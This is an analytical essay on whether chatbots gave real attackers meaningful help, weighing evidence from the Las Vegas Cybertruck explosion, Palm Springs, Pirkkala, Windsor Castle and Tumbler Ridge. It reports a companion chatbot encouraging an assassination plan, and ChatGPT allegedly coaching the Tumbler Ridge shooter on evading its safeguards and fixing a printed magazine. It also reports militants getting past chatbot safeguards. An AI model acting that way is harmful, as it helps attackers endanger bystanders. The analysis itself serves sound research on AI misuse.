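# Do chatbots give real attackers meaningful help? The evidence from the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion and later cases

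## The Las Vegas explosion and what uplift means

On the morning of January 1, 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck full of fireworks and camping fuel exploded at the entrance of the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier in the US Army's Special Forces, had shot himself in the head moments before. Seven bystanders suffered minor injuries, and the hotel took almost no damage. Six days later Las Vegas police announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help plan the attack.

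Since the Las Vegas explosion, police in several countries have reported that people who carried out or planned attacks had consulted a chatbot. People disagree about whether the chatbots made those attacks more likely, deadlier or easier, or just took the place of a web search. The disputed effect is usually called uplift, which means the ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system, beyond what that person could have done without it.

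### What police disclosed

Livelsberger's military record made him look like someone who would not need a chatbot's help. He had served since 2006, deployed twice to Afghanistan and earned five Bronze Stars, Copp, Durkin Richer and colleagues reported in *Army Green Beret Matthew Livelsberger died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound* (2025). He also had a documented history of post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025). In notes on his phone, he called the explosion a wake-up call for the country and wrote that he needed to cleanse his mind of the comrades he had lost and the lives he had taken.

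Officials at first treated the explosion mainly as a suicide. On January 3 one of them said it "ultimately appears to be a tragic case of suicide," according to Michigan Public's *The soldier who died in Cybertruck explosion...* (2025). The role of AI became public on January 7, when police showed some of Livelsberger's ChatGPT questions on slides at a press conference. He had asked about explosives, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning*. He had also asked about buying guns. He asked all the questions within about an hour. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reports at least 17 questions, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal later used a list of 22.

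The timing of Livelsberger's questions to ChatGPT matters more than their number. He asked them on December 27, the day before he picked up the truck. His log, described in the Scripps News report *Investigators: Soldier used AI to plan Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion*, shows that he bought two guns that same day and exploding rifle targets the day after. On December 31 he was still planning to set off the explosion at the Grand Canyon, and investigators do not know why he drove on to Las Vegas. So he used ChatGPT after he had some kind of attack in mind, but before he had settled on the one he carried out.

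### Uplift is a difference

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker did with a chatbot and what the same person would have done without it. The baseline is whatever the attacker would have used instead, such as a search engine, manuals, training or an accomplice. Even a complete chat log doesn't contain this baseline, so police would still have to estimate it to work out the uplift.

It helps to split the harm into parts. For a group of would-be attackers over some period:

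expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success

"Success" here means that the attack hurts someone or destroys something, and a failed attempt counts as zero. The uplift in harm is this product with chatbots minus the product without them. For a single person, the probability that he tries replaces the number of attempts.

Because the parts multiply, modest changes in each combine into a larger one. If chatbots led to 10% more attempts, made each attempt 10% more likely to succeed, and made each success 10% more harmful, expected harm would rise by about 33% (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33). Each of those changes would be hard to spot on its own. An attacker's chance of success can also fall, either because the chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer or because the company notices the questions and calls the police.

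The formula does not include time saved, which needs to be measured separately. Suppose twenty people have each decided to attack a public event next month. With a search engine and manuals, each needs ten hours of reading to arrive at a plan. A quarter of the attempts succeed, and a successful attack injures four people on average, so the expected harm is 20 × 0.25 × 4 = 20 injuries. Now suppose all twenty use a chatbot that gets them to the same plan in one hour. They save 180 hours in total, but they still buy the same materials, attack on the same day and fail at the same rate. The expected harm is still 20 injuries, so the uplift in harm is zero even though all twenty used AI to plan an attack.

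The saved time can still matter. Perhaps the ten hours of reading would have made another five people give up out of boredom or second thoughts. With the chatbot they go ahead, so attempts rise to 25 and expected injuries increase. Or perhaps a shorter preparation gives a worried relative less time to notice, which raises the chance of success. But in both cases the saved time increases harm by raising one part of the formula, and somebody has to show that it did.

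### What the answers could have changed

Without ChatGPT, Livelsberger would almost certainly still have done something. He had a history of suicidal thoughts, and a law enforcement official told Copp and colleagues that he may have fought with his wife shortly before he rented the truck and bought the guns. The questions that police made public were about materials and how to get them, not about whether to go through with the attack. The chatbot could still have mattered if a man already set on suicide learned from it, within an hour, that a spectacular attack was feasible and that he could buy the materials legally, and chose the attack as a result. That can't be ruled out, but nobody has produced evidence for it.

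Livelsberger's military career bears on his chance of success, but being a Green Beret did not necessarily make him an expert in explosives. Special Forces soldiers specialize, and SOFREP's *The Trump Hotel Cybertruck bomber was an active duty Green Beret* says he began as a communications specialist. His questions to ChatGPT also suggest gaps in his knowledge, since people don't usually ask about things they know well. The device itself doesn't suggest that ChatGPT gave him a large technical advantage. Kenny Cooper, an agent of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), said its sophistication was "not what we would expect" from someone with that military experience.

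Livelsberger used consumer goods, and police said he had bought both guns legally. No step of the plan required a restricted ingredient or a rare skill, where outside help would matter most. ChatGPT could only make the planning more convenient, by telling him which products to look for, where to buy them, and what the law allowed on his route.

Police did make one specific claim of uplift. According to Tom's Hardware, Assistant Sheriff Dori Koren confirmed that ChatGPT had been instrumental in making Livelsberger's plan work, because it gave him a figure for the ammunition speed he would need to set off the explosives. "Instrumental" is the outlet's paraphrase. At the same press conference, Cooper said that the ignition could have had several sources, including an electrical short in the truck, and that investigators could neither confirm nor rule out any of them. The answer about ammunition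 may therefore have had nothing to do with the explosion. Koren also said that the exploding targets Livelsberger bought were not the product he believed he was buying, so he was applying whatever he had learned about that product to a different one.

The harm per success was low in this case, partly by luck. Clark County Sheriff Kevin McMahill said that the steel-sided truck had absorbed much of the force and sent it upward, and that Livelsberger had likely planned something more damaging. Livelsberger wrote that he had no intent to kill anyone else, but investigators found materials in the truck that suggested otherwise, and Cooper said the result could have been much worse. Uplift concerns expected harm, so seven minor injuries do not prove that the chatbot's answers were harmless. If advice on quantities led him to load more into the truck than he would have without it, that advice raised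 the expected harm even though the truck happened to contain the blast. It is unknown whether he followed any such advice.

Time is the one thing ChatGPT very probably did save him, since an hour of questions replaced a longer period of searching and reading. But he asked those questions five days before the explosion and spent several of those days driving across the Southwest, so he could have found another afternoon for research.

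### What the public record leaves out

Police showed questions the attacker had asked ChatGPT but did not publish a full transcript with the answers, which are the part that could have helped him. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet and warned him against harmful or illegal activities. That may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot read the conversation to check.

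Reporters later typed the questions into ChatGPT themselves. The Verge, in *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect in the Cybertruck explosion* (2025), found that the queries still worked and that most search methods would turn up the same information. For *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a Las Vegas Review-Journal reporter put all 22 questions to ChatGPT and got in-depth answers to 21 in under eight minutes. The one refusal concerned ammunition, the subject on which police had called ChatGPT instrumental. The rerun can't show whether ChatGPT also refused Livelsberger, because OpenAI changes its models often and the same model can answer the same question differently on different days. These were safeguard tests, which checked whether the chatbot would answer and did not measure what a person could do with the answers.

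On November 3, 2025, the police published a 78-page review of their response to the explosion. They described the attack as premeditated, with the potential for mass casualties, and concluded that Livelsberger had acted alone and had used generative AI to help plan it. Bussey noted in *Questions grow about soldier's Tesla Cybertruck attack at Trump Las Vegas hotel* (2025) that they did not call it terrorism. (Bussey gives six injured, while the Review-Journal's account of the same review gives seven.) Press accounts of the review contain no estimate of how much the AI helped. Most of the review's recommendations deal with things like radio communication, staffing and the hazards of burning electric-car batteries.

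Police recovered Livelsberger's chat history and internet searches from one of his phones, according to The Black Vault's *Las Vegas police release full report on Cybertruck explosion*. The searches are the closest thing this case will have to a baseline for measuring uplift. If he had already found the same information on the web, ChatGPT probably added little. It would be real evidence of uplift if he had searched without success and then turned to ChatGPT. Police have not published a comparison and may no longer be able to. On January 9, 2025, the Department of Defense classified the manifesto from the same phone, and the case passed to federal authorities.

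### "Game-changer" or public library

McMahill expressed none of this uncertainty on January 7. He called the use of generative AI a "game-changer," and said it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help "build a particular device." The second statement may be correct, but it doesn't support the first, because a tool can be used for the first time without being decisive.

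OpenAI replied that the information was already public. Judging that argument in general requires controlled tests. It is plausible in this case but incomplete, because public information can still take a lot of work to find, sort and understand.

Many of the experts who spoke to the Review-Journal were answering different questions, although the paper presented them as divided. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University addressed uplift and saw nothing in the exchanges that Livelsberger couldn't have found elsewhere. He said he would worry if a chatbot had produced hard-to-get information about a biological weapon. David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University compared ChatGPT to the public library and said it differed from a search engine in speed and interface, which amounts to saying that it saves time. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, addressed safeguards. She thought a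 model should plainly "just shut down" such questions, and that the failure to do so was bad in itself because it showed that OpenAI's controls did not work as intended. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach worried about accountability when software helps someone commit a crime and the people behind it are shielded from liability.

Maynard and Pierson can both be right. A chatbot can answer questions it should have refused and still make no difference to the attack. The failure is still worth knowing about, because the next person to discover the same weakness might know less than Livelsberger did, or want information that is harder to find.

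Experts disagreed about how alarming the case was. Ahmed Banafa of San Jose State University called it "the worst-case scenario that we are afraid of," in Johns's *Bay Area experts divided on Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect's use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Johns that he did not see how it changed the game. Richman's view is more convincing. A worst case would involve many deaths, or at least an attacker who could not have managed without the chatbot, and Las Vegas had neither. But Banafa also pointed out that a company can block a dangerous question or alert the authorities, which the library comparison misses. McMahill doubted that anything could have flagged Livelsberger's questions in advance. If companies did build such a system, using a chatbot could lower an attacker's chance of success.

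### What "used AI" asserts

Other officials had worried about this before McMahill did. Wired reported in January 2025 that US intelligence analysts had spent the previous year warning that extremists might turn to AI tools to plan attacks, including attacks on the power grid. The analysts were right that people would use the tools, but their forecasts were not evidence that the tools make people more dangerous.

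Europol, the European Union's police agency, had been more precise in a March 2023 report on ChatGPT and law enforcement. It acknowledged that the information was already freely available online, but worried about how much faster a person who knew nothing about a type of crime could learn about it. In the terms used above, that is a claim about time saved. Europol also suggested that the saved time would bring in newcomers and make their crimes easier to carry out, which is sensible but was a prediction at the time.

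By August 2026, official wording, at least, had become more guarded. On August 21 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) arrested a minor in Montreal after a tip from the FBI. The RCMP alleged in *Minor arrested on terrorism allegations* (2026) that he had been planning an attack at a school, had posted threats on Telegram, and had "used artificial intelligence in the potential planning of an attack." Police had not laid charges but were seeking a peace bond, a court order that lets the authorities monitor a person and impose conditions without a conviction. They did not name the AI product, describe any questions, or say whether the alleged AI use was connected to the FBI's tip.

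The headlines left out the hedges in the police wording. Global News's *Montreal youth accused of using AI to plot school attack* (2026) drops "potential" and makes the use of AI sound like the substance of the accusation. A hurried reader of CTV News's *FBI lead RCMP to arrest minor allegedly planning school attack using AI* (2026) could think the AI was the weapon. CTV's article quoted the police wording accurately, but far more people see a headline than read the second paragraph.

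Even the careful version asserts very little. "Used AI" means that a person typed something into an AI product in connection with a plan. The product may have given a detailed tutorial, a wrong answer or a refusal, or the person may have asked only about bus times or the spelling of a threat. The phrase does not establish that the person acted on the response. Most importantly, it leaves out the baseline, which is what the person could have done without AI, and uplift cannot be assessed without that comparison.

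Police have little reason to find out what the AI contributed. A log of questions about explosives is equally good evidence of planning and intent whether or not the answers were useful. A defense lawyer, or a lawyer suing an AI company, is most likely to pursue the question. In Las Vegas the suspect is dead, so there will be no criminal trial. In Montreal, a judge can grant a peace bond without anyone establishing what the AI contributed.

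## What police and court records show in other attacks

Prosecutors, judges and reporters have described in detail four other attacks, in California, Finland, England and British Columbia. In their chatbot conversations, one attacker asked about explosives, one worked on a manifesto, one sought affection, and one allegedly got tactical advice.

### Palm Springs: a chatbot and an accomplice

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The bomb killed him, injured other people and gutted the building. Bartkus believed that people should not be born, and officials said he had targeted the clinic deliberately.

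The evidence that Bartkus used AI comes from the case against Daniel Park, 32, of Kent, Washington, whom federal prosecutors charged in June 2025 with providing material support to terrorists. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges*, three days before Park came to stay with him, Bartkus used an AI chat application to look into making powerful explosions. Park arrived on January 25, so the chat took place almost four months before the bombing. When prosecutors announced the charge, they did not name the application or say how it had answered.

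Bartkus allegedly had a lot of other help. Prosecutors said Park shipped him about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate, which can be used to make explosives, shortly before visiting him for two weeks, and paid for another 90 pounds days before the attack. The affidavit describes the two men "running experiments" during the visit in a garage where investigators later found large amounts of bomb-making chemicals. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that investigators also found handwritten explosive equations at Park's home. An FBI official said one recipe resembled the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb. Bartkus also seems to have had years of practice. ABC News' *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube* describes videos going back at least six years, several of which appear to show tests of homemade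 devices.

The chat probably didn't influence the choice of material, because Park had been buying ammonium nitrate since October 2022. There is also no sign that it gave Bartkus the idea of an attack. He and Park had met in online forums for people who oppose human reproduction. If the chat helped, it more likely increased the harm a successful attack would do than the chance of success, because Ding and colleagues report that the conversation centered on how to get the most powerful blast.

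Bartkus had chemicals, experience and a place to test things, so he was well placed to use a good answer from a chatbot but also to manage without one, especially with a collaborator in the house for two weeks. To show uplift, investigators would need the chatbot's answers and some evidence that Bartkus changed his device because of them. They could not even establish conclusively that the bomb contained ammonium nitrate, although their analysis of the blast site showed that it could have.

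A trial might have revealed more, because Park's lawyers would have had a reason to argue that Bartkus got his knowledge from a source other than Park. The chat records would have been an obvious place to look. But Scripps News (2025) reported that Park died in federal custody within weeks of his arrest, so the allegations against him never went to a jury. Staff had found him unresponsive at a Los Angeles detention center, according to MCAC's *Alleged accomplice in California fertility clinic bombing dies in federal custody*, a news digest from a Maryland intelligence center.

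### Pirkkala: what a knife attack requires

Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at their school in Pirkkala, southern Finland. All three survived. He had emailed a manifesto to a newspaper just before the attack. In it, he claimed to have used ChatGPT in his planning, according to same-day reporting collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026).

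Police later said the boy had made hundreds of searches using AI. He had asked about stabbing, human anatomy, mass killings, school shootings, police procedures, concealing evidence and manifestos, according to a summary of *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder* by the Finnish public broadcaster Yle. According to an analysis cited by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he spent months using a chatbot to refine his manifesto and plan.

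The figure of "hundreds" indicates how preoccupied he was, but it is weak evidence of how much he learned. It is also unclear what police counted, because many search engines now put an AI-written answer above their ordinary results. "Searches using AI" could mean anything from a long conversation with ChatGPT to a web search.

The Pirkanmaa District Court convicted the boy of three attempted murders. According to court reporting in the AI Incident Database, the court found that he wanted to kill the girls and become famous. A psychiatric evaluation found that he was not criminally responsible, meaning he did not understand his actions or their consequences. The court therefore imposed no punishment, but it ordered him to pay the victims about 39,600 euros, and Finland's public health authority sent him to involuntary psychiatric treatment. None of these decisions depended on what the AI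 had contributed.

A knife attack at school requires very little information. Almost every kitchen has a knife, and a pupil already knows the building and the timetable. Whatever the boy read about police procedures or hiding evidence was of little use to him, since he had sent his manifesto to a newspaper, and police arrested him 12 minutes after the alarm. His questions about anatomy are more worrying because that knowledge could make an attack deadlier. But the girls' injuries were not life-threatening, and any school library has books on anatomy.

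If AI mattered in Pirkkala, it probably did so by making the attempt more likely. A 16-year-old who plans an attack alone may get bored or frightened and drop it. A chatbot that helps him polish his manifesto for months could keep him interested and make the plan feel like a serious project. He may also have been so fixated that, without a chatbot, he would have filled notebooks instead. The number of queries is consistent with both explanations. The full conversations might show which is right, particularly if they showed him wavering and the chatbot helping him carry on.

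### Windsor Castle: encouragement without instructions

The case of Jaswant Singh Chail is the oldest of the four and has the best public record. On Christmas morning 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was available, a police officer found Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act. The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing him. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives dates for both his preparations and his chats with a chatbot.

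Chail had a plan and a weapon before he started using the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre in Amritsar, India. He bought the crossbow on November 9. On December 2 he joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and named his companion Sarai. Chail later told another psychiatrist that he had planned for only two or three months, but that would still mean he started before he joined Replika.

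Sarai mostly gave him approval. On December 5 he told it he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. Eight days later he asked if it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said no. On December 22 he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, and it assured him this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

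Nothing in these exchanges taught Chail how to use a crossbow or get past a guard. The closest thing to practical information is a line in his journal, where he wrote that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle. This may not have come from the app, because Chail had heard a female voice as a child and believed that it and the app were the same person. He continued to experience "Sarai" in the hospital until he received medication.

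Besides giving a person information that changes what he is able to do, a chatbot can encourage him, which changes what he is willing to do. In the formula for expected harm, encouragement mainly affects the number of attempts. This concern remains even if the same facts are on the web, because published material can't reassure a particular reader, when he asks, that he isn't mad.

A chatbot's encouragement also has to be compared with the encouragement a person would have had without it. People get encouragement from friends and forums, as Bartkus and Park allegedly did. Chail seems to have had nobody, and wrote that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, his chatbot. Sarai may have made him more determined if he would otherwise have told no one, but if he would otherwise have confided in a friend, the chatbot also replaced someone who could have called the police.

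Not all of Sarai's messages pushed Chail toward the attack. On December 11, when he said he would probably die, it told him that his purpose was to live. Two months after his arrest, he told detectives that he had remembered those words in the castle grounds, realized he was not a killer, and walked out to the officer. His account was convenient for a suspect, and he had told that same officer that he intended to kill the Queen, but the message is in the record. If his account is true, the chatbot helped to stop him after making him more willing to set out.

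The psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's diagnosis. Dr Brown, who was responsible for his care at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he'd had a first episode of psychosis along with depression. Brown said that Chail, lonely and suicidal, would have been "particularly vulnerable to the encouragement" that the chatbot, Sarai, appeared to have given. Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motivation. He thought of Sarai as one of several angels, and said that they had encouraged him but never told him to kill the Queen.

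Hilliard accepted that Chail had become psychotic but found that he "harboured homicidal thoughts which he acted on before he became psychotic," according to The New Daily (2023). He sentenced Chail to nine years. Chail was to return to Broadmoor and, if he recovered, move to prison for the rest of his sentence, according to Fortune (2023). The Daily Beast, citing Sky News, reported that the court had heard Chail "was persuaded by" Sarai. That is too strong, because Chail bought his crossbow three weeks before he installed the app. Brown's evidence supports the weaker claim that Sarai may have strengthened his resolve in the last few weeks.

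### Tumbler Ridge: what OpenAI knew and what ChatGPT allegedly said

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. This attack is by far the deadliest of these cases, and the one where the most serious claims about a chatbot are still unproven.

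OpenAI has confirmed that its automated review system flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for describing scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk and banned the account (Mother Jones, 2026). She then used a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after police had named her (paNOW, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). The company contacted the RCMP after the shooting. It has since said that under its revised rules it would have sent the messages to police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026).

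What ChatGPT told her is much less certain. Most of the public claims come from two Mother Jones investigations by Mark Follman, published in September and November 2026. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as saying "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it." *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that these remarks were part of its advice on getting around its own safeguards. The September investigation also alleges that ChatGPT gave her tactical advice about mass killings, including how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom.

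The November investigation concerns equipment. In September 2025, three months after the ban, Van Rootselaar allegedly uploaded a photo of an ammunition magazine she had 3D-printed, and ChatGPT called it "super cute." ChatGPT later helped her with a mechanical problem, according to Owen (2026), in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*.

Follman relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when The Canadian Press asked about the September article. Canada's AI minister called the article's account horrifying but would not discuss the details during a police investigation. The RCMP said every company it asked for information had complied, so investigators may well have the conversations. The government of British Columbia does not have them, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler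 Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

If the quotations are genuine, the remarks about shotguns probably added little, because it takes no expertise to see that a gun is dangerous in a crowded room. The chatbot did not supply the guns either. Van Rootselaar took two from her home, according to a newspaper report reproduced by Edelson, a law firm representing victims. The remarks could still have encouraged her by treating a massacre as an interesting problem to discuss.

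The help with the magazine is harder to dismiss. A manual can't look at a photo of a homemade part and help its owner fix it, and a hobbyist on a forum who could might also ask what an 18-year-old wants it for. ChatGPT may have increased the harm if its advice made the magazine work and she used it in the attack. This would be the clearest technical uplift in any of the four cases, but neither condition has been confirmed, and the account so far depends on anonymous sources.

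Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026. Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia has filed its own suit. The April suits allege that GPT-4o played a crucial role (Michigan Public, 2026). The September suits allege that ChatGPT induced the attack (The Guardian, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning it but made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

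Inducement and failure to warn require different proof. To prove inducement, the plaintiffs have to show that Van Rootselaar would have been less likely to attack without ChatGPT, which is a claim about uplift. The failure-to-warn accusation depends on whether police would have prevented the attack if OpenAI had called them in June 2025, so OpenAI could be liable for staying silent even if ChatGPT added nothing to the attack. That accusation is strong partly because she used a chatbot, which led a safety team to debate calling the police eight months before the attack. There would have been no such debate if she had got her ideas from books.

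A coroner's inquest into the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting will examine the role of AI, how the weapons were acquired and the availability of mental health services, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

### Jonathan Hall and the "terrorist chatbot"

Jonathan Hall KC, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, reports to Parliament on how the terrorism laws are working. He has worried more about chatbots encouraging attackers than about chatbots giving them information. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, published in July 2025, Hall (2025) considered seven kinds of terrorist harm from generative AI and called radicalization by chatbots "the most difficult problem."

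Kye Allen's *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (2025) quotes Hall's warning that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic." Hall meant chatbots built to draw users into extremism, and he took the popularity of sex chatbots as a sign that people could form strong attachments to them. He tested the idea on Character.ai, an app where users create and talk to AI characters. A character presented as an Islamic State commander praised the group and tried to recruit him. Hall did not claim that terrorists were already building such chatbots, and someone had apparently made the commander as satire or provocation. Allen, who researches extremism, also tried some characters. One whose name resembled the Christchurch mosque attacker's told him it was "a random thermal camera from the future."

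Nobody can prosecute a chatbot, and its maker may not be liable for harmful output they didn't intend. Hall therefore suggested considering a new offence of making or supplying a program "specifically designed to stir up hatred" on the basis of race, religion or sexuality.

Hall also wrote that Chail's was the only case he knew of anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed attack planning. Allen correctly replied in December 2025 that this was no longer true, and listed Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala among the later cases. But Allen still regarded Chail's as the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping to radicalize someone toward violence, with a French case before the courts that might become the second. Even "helping to radicalize" seems too strong, since Chail had planned an assassination and bought a weapon before he began chatting with Sarai. His case is better evidence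 that a chatbot can encourage someone who already wants to attack.

Hall's offence was still a proposal when Allen wrote, and Allen urged policymakers to consider whether the law needed to change. The offence as worded would not have covered the chatbots in these cases, because it would apply only to those "specifically designed" to stir up hatred. Replika was designed for companionship and ChatGPT as a general assistant. Allen found little evidence that any purpose-built extremist chatbots existed.

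## What case collections, former fighters and company records show

Court records describe attackers one at a time, so they can't show how common chatbots have become in attack planning. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has begun counting such cases. In October 2026, ICCT researchers Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova analyzed twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in *Tell me how to make a bomb*. They focused on chatbots that played a part in operations and set aside the many extremists who use AI to make or spread propaganda. They found at least eleven plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025, and called AI "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities."

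The collection shows that the Las Vegas explosion was not an isolated case. But it can't show that AI is a key feature of terrorism, because the researchers included only plots that involved AI. They compared these twelve plots with experts' assessments of how terrorists might misuse AI, not with plots that didn't involve AI.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose 40% of adults in a country use chatbots, and chatbots have no effect on who attacks or how well. About 40 of every 100 attackers would then be chatbot users. Many would probably have asked about their plans, since people who use a chatbot for recipes and homework tend to use it for other things. If only 10% of adults had used chatbots two years earlier, the number of chatbot users per 100 attackers would have quadrupled with no increase in attacks. Police have also learned to look for chat logs, which raises the count further.

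If chatbots increased the number of attempted attacks, chatbot users would be overrepresented among attackers. If using a chatbot doubled a person's chance of attempting an attack, users would make up 57% of attackers instead of 40%. (Of every 100 people, the 40 users count double and the 60 non-users count once, which gives 80 out of 140.) But attacks are rare. Among 20 attackers, that would mean about 11 users instead of 8, and chance alone would produce 11 or more about one time in eight. Even a clear surplus might only reflect that attackers tend to be young men, if young men use chatbots more than other people do.

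The share also doesn't measure how deadly the attacks are. If chatbots made every user's attack twice as harmful but led nobody new to attack, the share would stay at 40%. To detect the added harm, researchers would have to compare how often attacks with and without AI failed and how many people they hurt, while allowing for differences in the attackers' skill and choice of weapon.

### What former Boko Haram fighters said

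Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria, for a study she published in July 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They came from both of Boko Haram's rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and the group known as JAS.

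They described far more organized use than a lone attacker's, with units dedicated to AI in both factions. One former ISWAP fighter recalled foreign trainers gathering the top people in a room and demonstrating AI on a big screen, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an Agence France-Presse report. The fighters used most of the well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and got past their safeguards. Juelich told the agency that requests about explosives were where "safeguards should kick in, and they haven't."

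A former JAS commander said that advice from AI had made the group's bombs more powerful. A former ISWAP member said that the group had learned from AI-assisted analysis to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. Another said that studying tactics with AI could reduce the group's casualties.

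The fighters also used AI to learn to jump motorcycles over the trenches that the Nigerian army had dug around its positions, after seeing motorcycles jump over bridges in a movie. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in the AI-guided training and eight succeeded. One of Juelich's interviewees said that they could jump in the next attack. Another former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). The 18 deaths suggest that the motorcycle training still involved a good deal of trial and error.

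It is hard to say how much of the jump to credit to the chatbot, because the idea came from a film and the skill came from practice. The other improvements are also hard to attribute, because the foreign trainers, the new units and the chatbots were all part of one modernization effort. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) had no comparison group of fighters who got the trainers without the chatbots. It also relied on former fighters' memories. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, but most of the AI use they covered was in 2023 and 2024, and the fighters may remember an impressive new tool better than weeks of dull practice. Both the chatbots and their safeguards have changed a lot since 2024, so the study can't show whether the same group would get more or less help today.

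Even so, Juelich's study is better evidence of uplift than the police cases in Las Vegas, Palm Springs or Pirkkala. Several people described changes in what their group did, and those changes can be compared with the period when the group faced the trenches and could not cross them. An insurgency also fights many times, so it can test a chatbot's advice, discard what fails and teach the rest to others, while someone planning a single attack alone can do very little of that.

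### What OpenAI sees in its logs

AI companies can read the whole conversation, including the chatbot's answers, which were missing from the Las Vegas record. Since 2024, OpenAI has published threat intelligence reports on misuse of its own service. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people fitting ChatGPT into their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that OpenAI had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in every case, according to Scripps News.

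OpenAI's 2026 reports mostly suggest the same thing, although the cases involve scams and propaganda more than violence. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, notes that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The posting accounts' popularity seemed to matter more than the AI. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes propagandists who asked for code to automate and scale up their work across several social media sites. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), in October the company exposed a fake research center under Russian control, but the center's unwitting employees had apparently written much of its material themselves.

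One case in the February report comes unusually close to showing what happens without ChatGPT's help. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. But the operation had hundreds of staff and access to other AI models, so the case is weak evidence of how a refusal would affect a teenager planning an attack alone.

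OpenAI admits that it usually can't measure the harm. It estimated that one romance scam from Cambodia was defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers typed, which it could not verify. A company's logs also cover only its own service. In October 2025 OpenAI confirmed that someone it had banned was also the subject of a report by its competitor Anthropic, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

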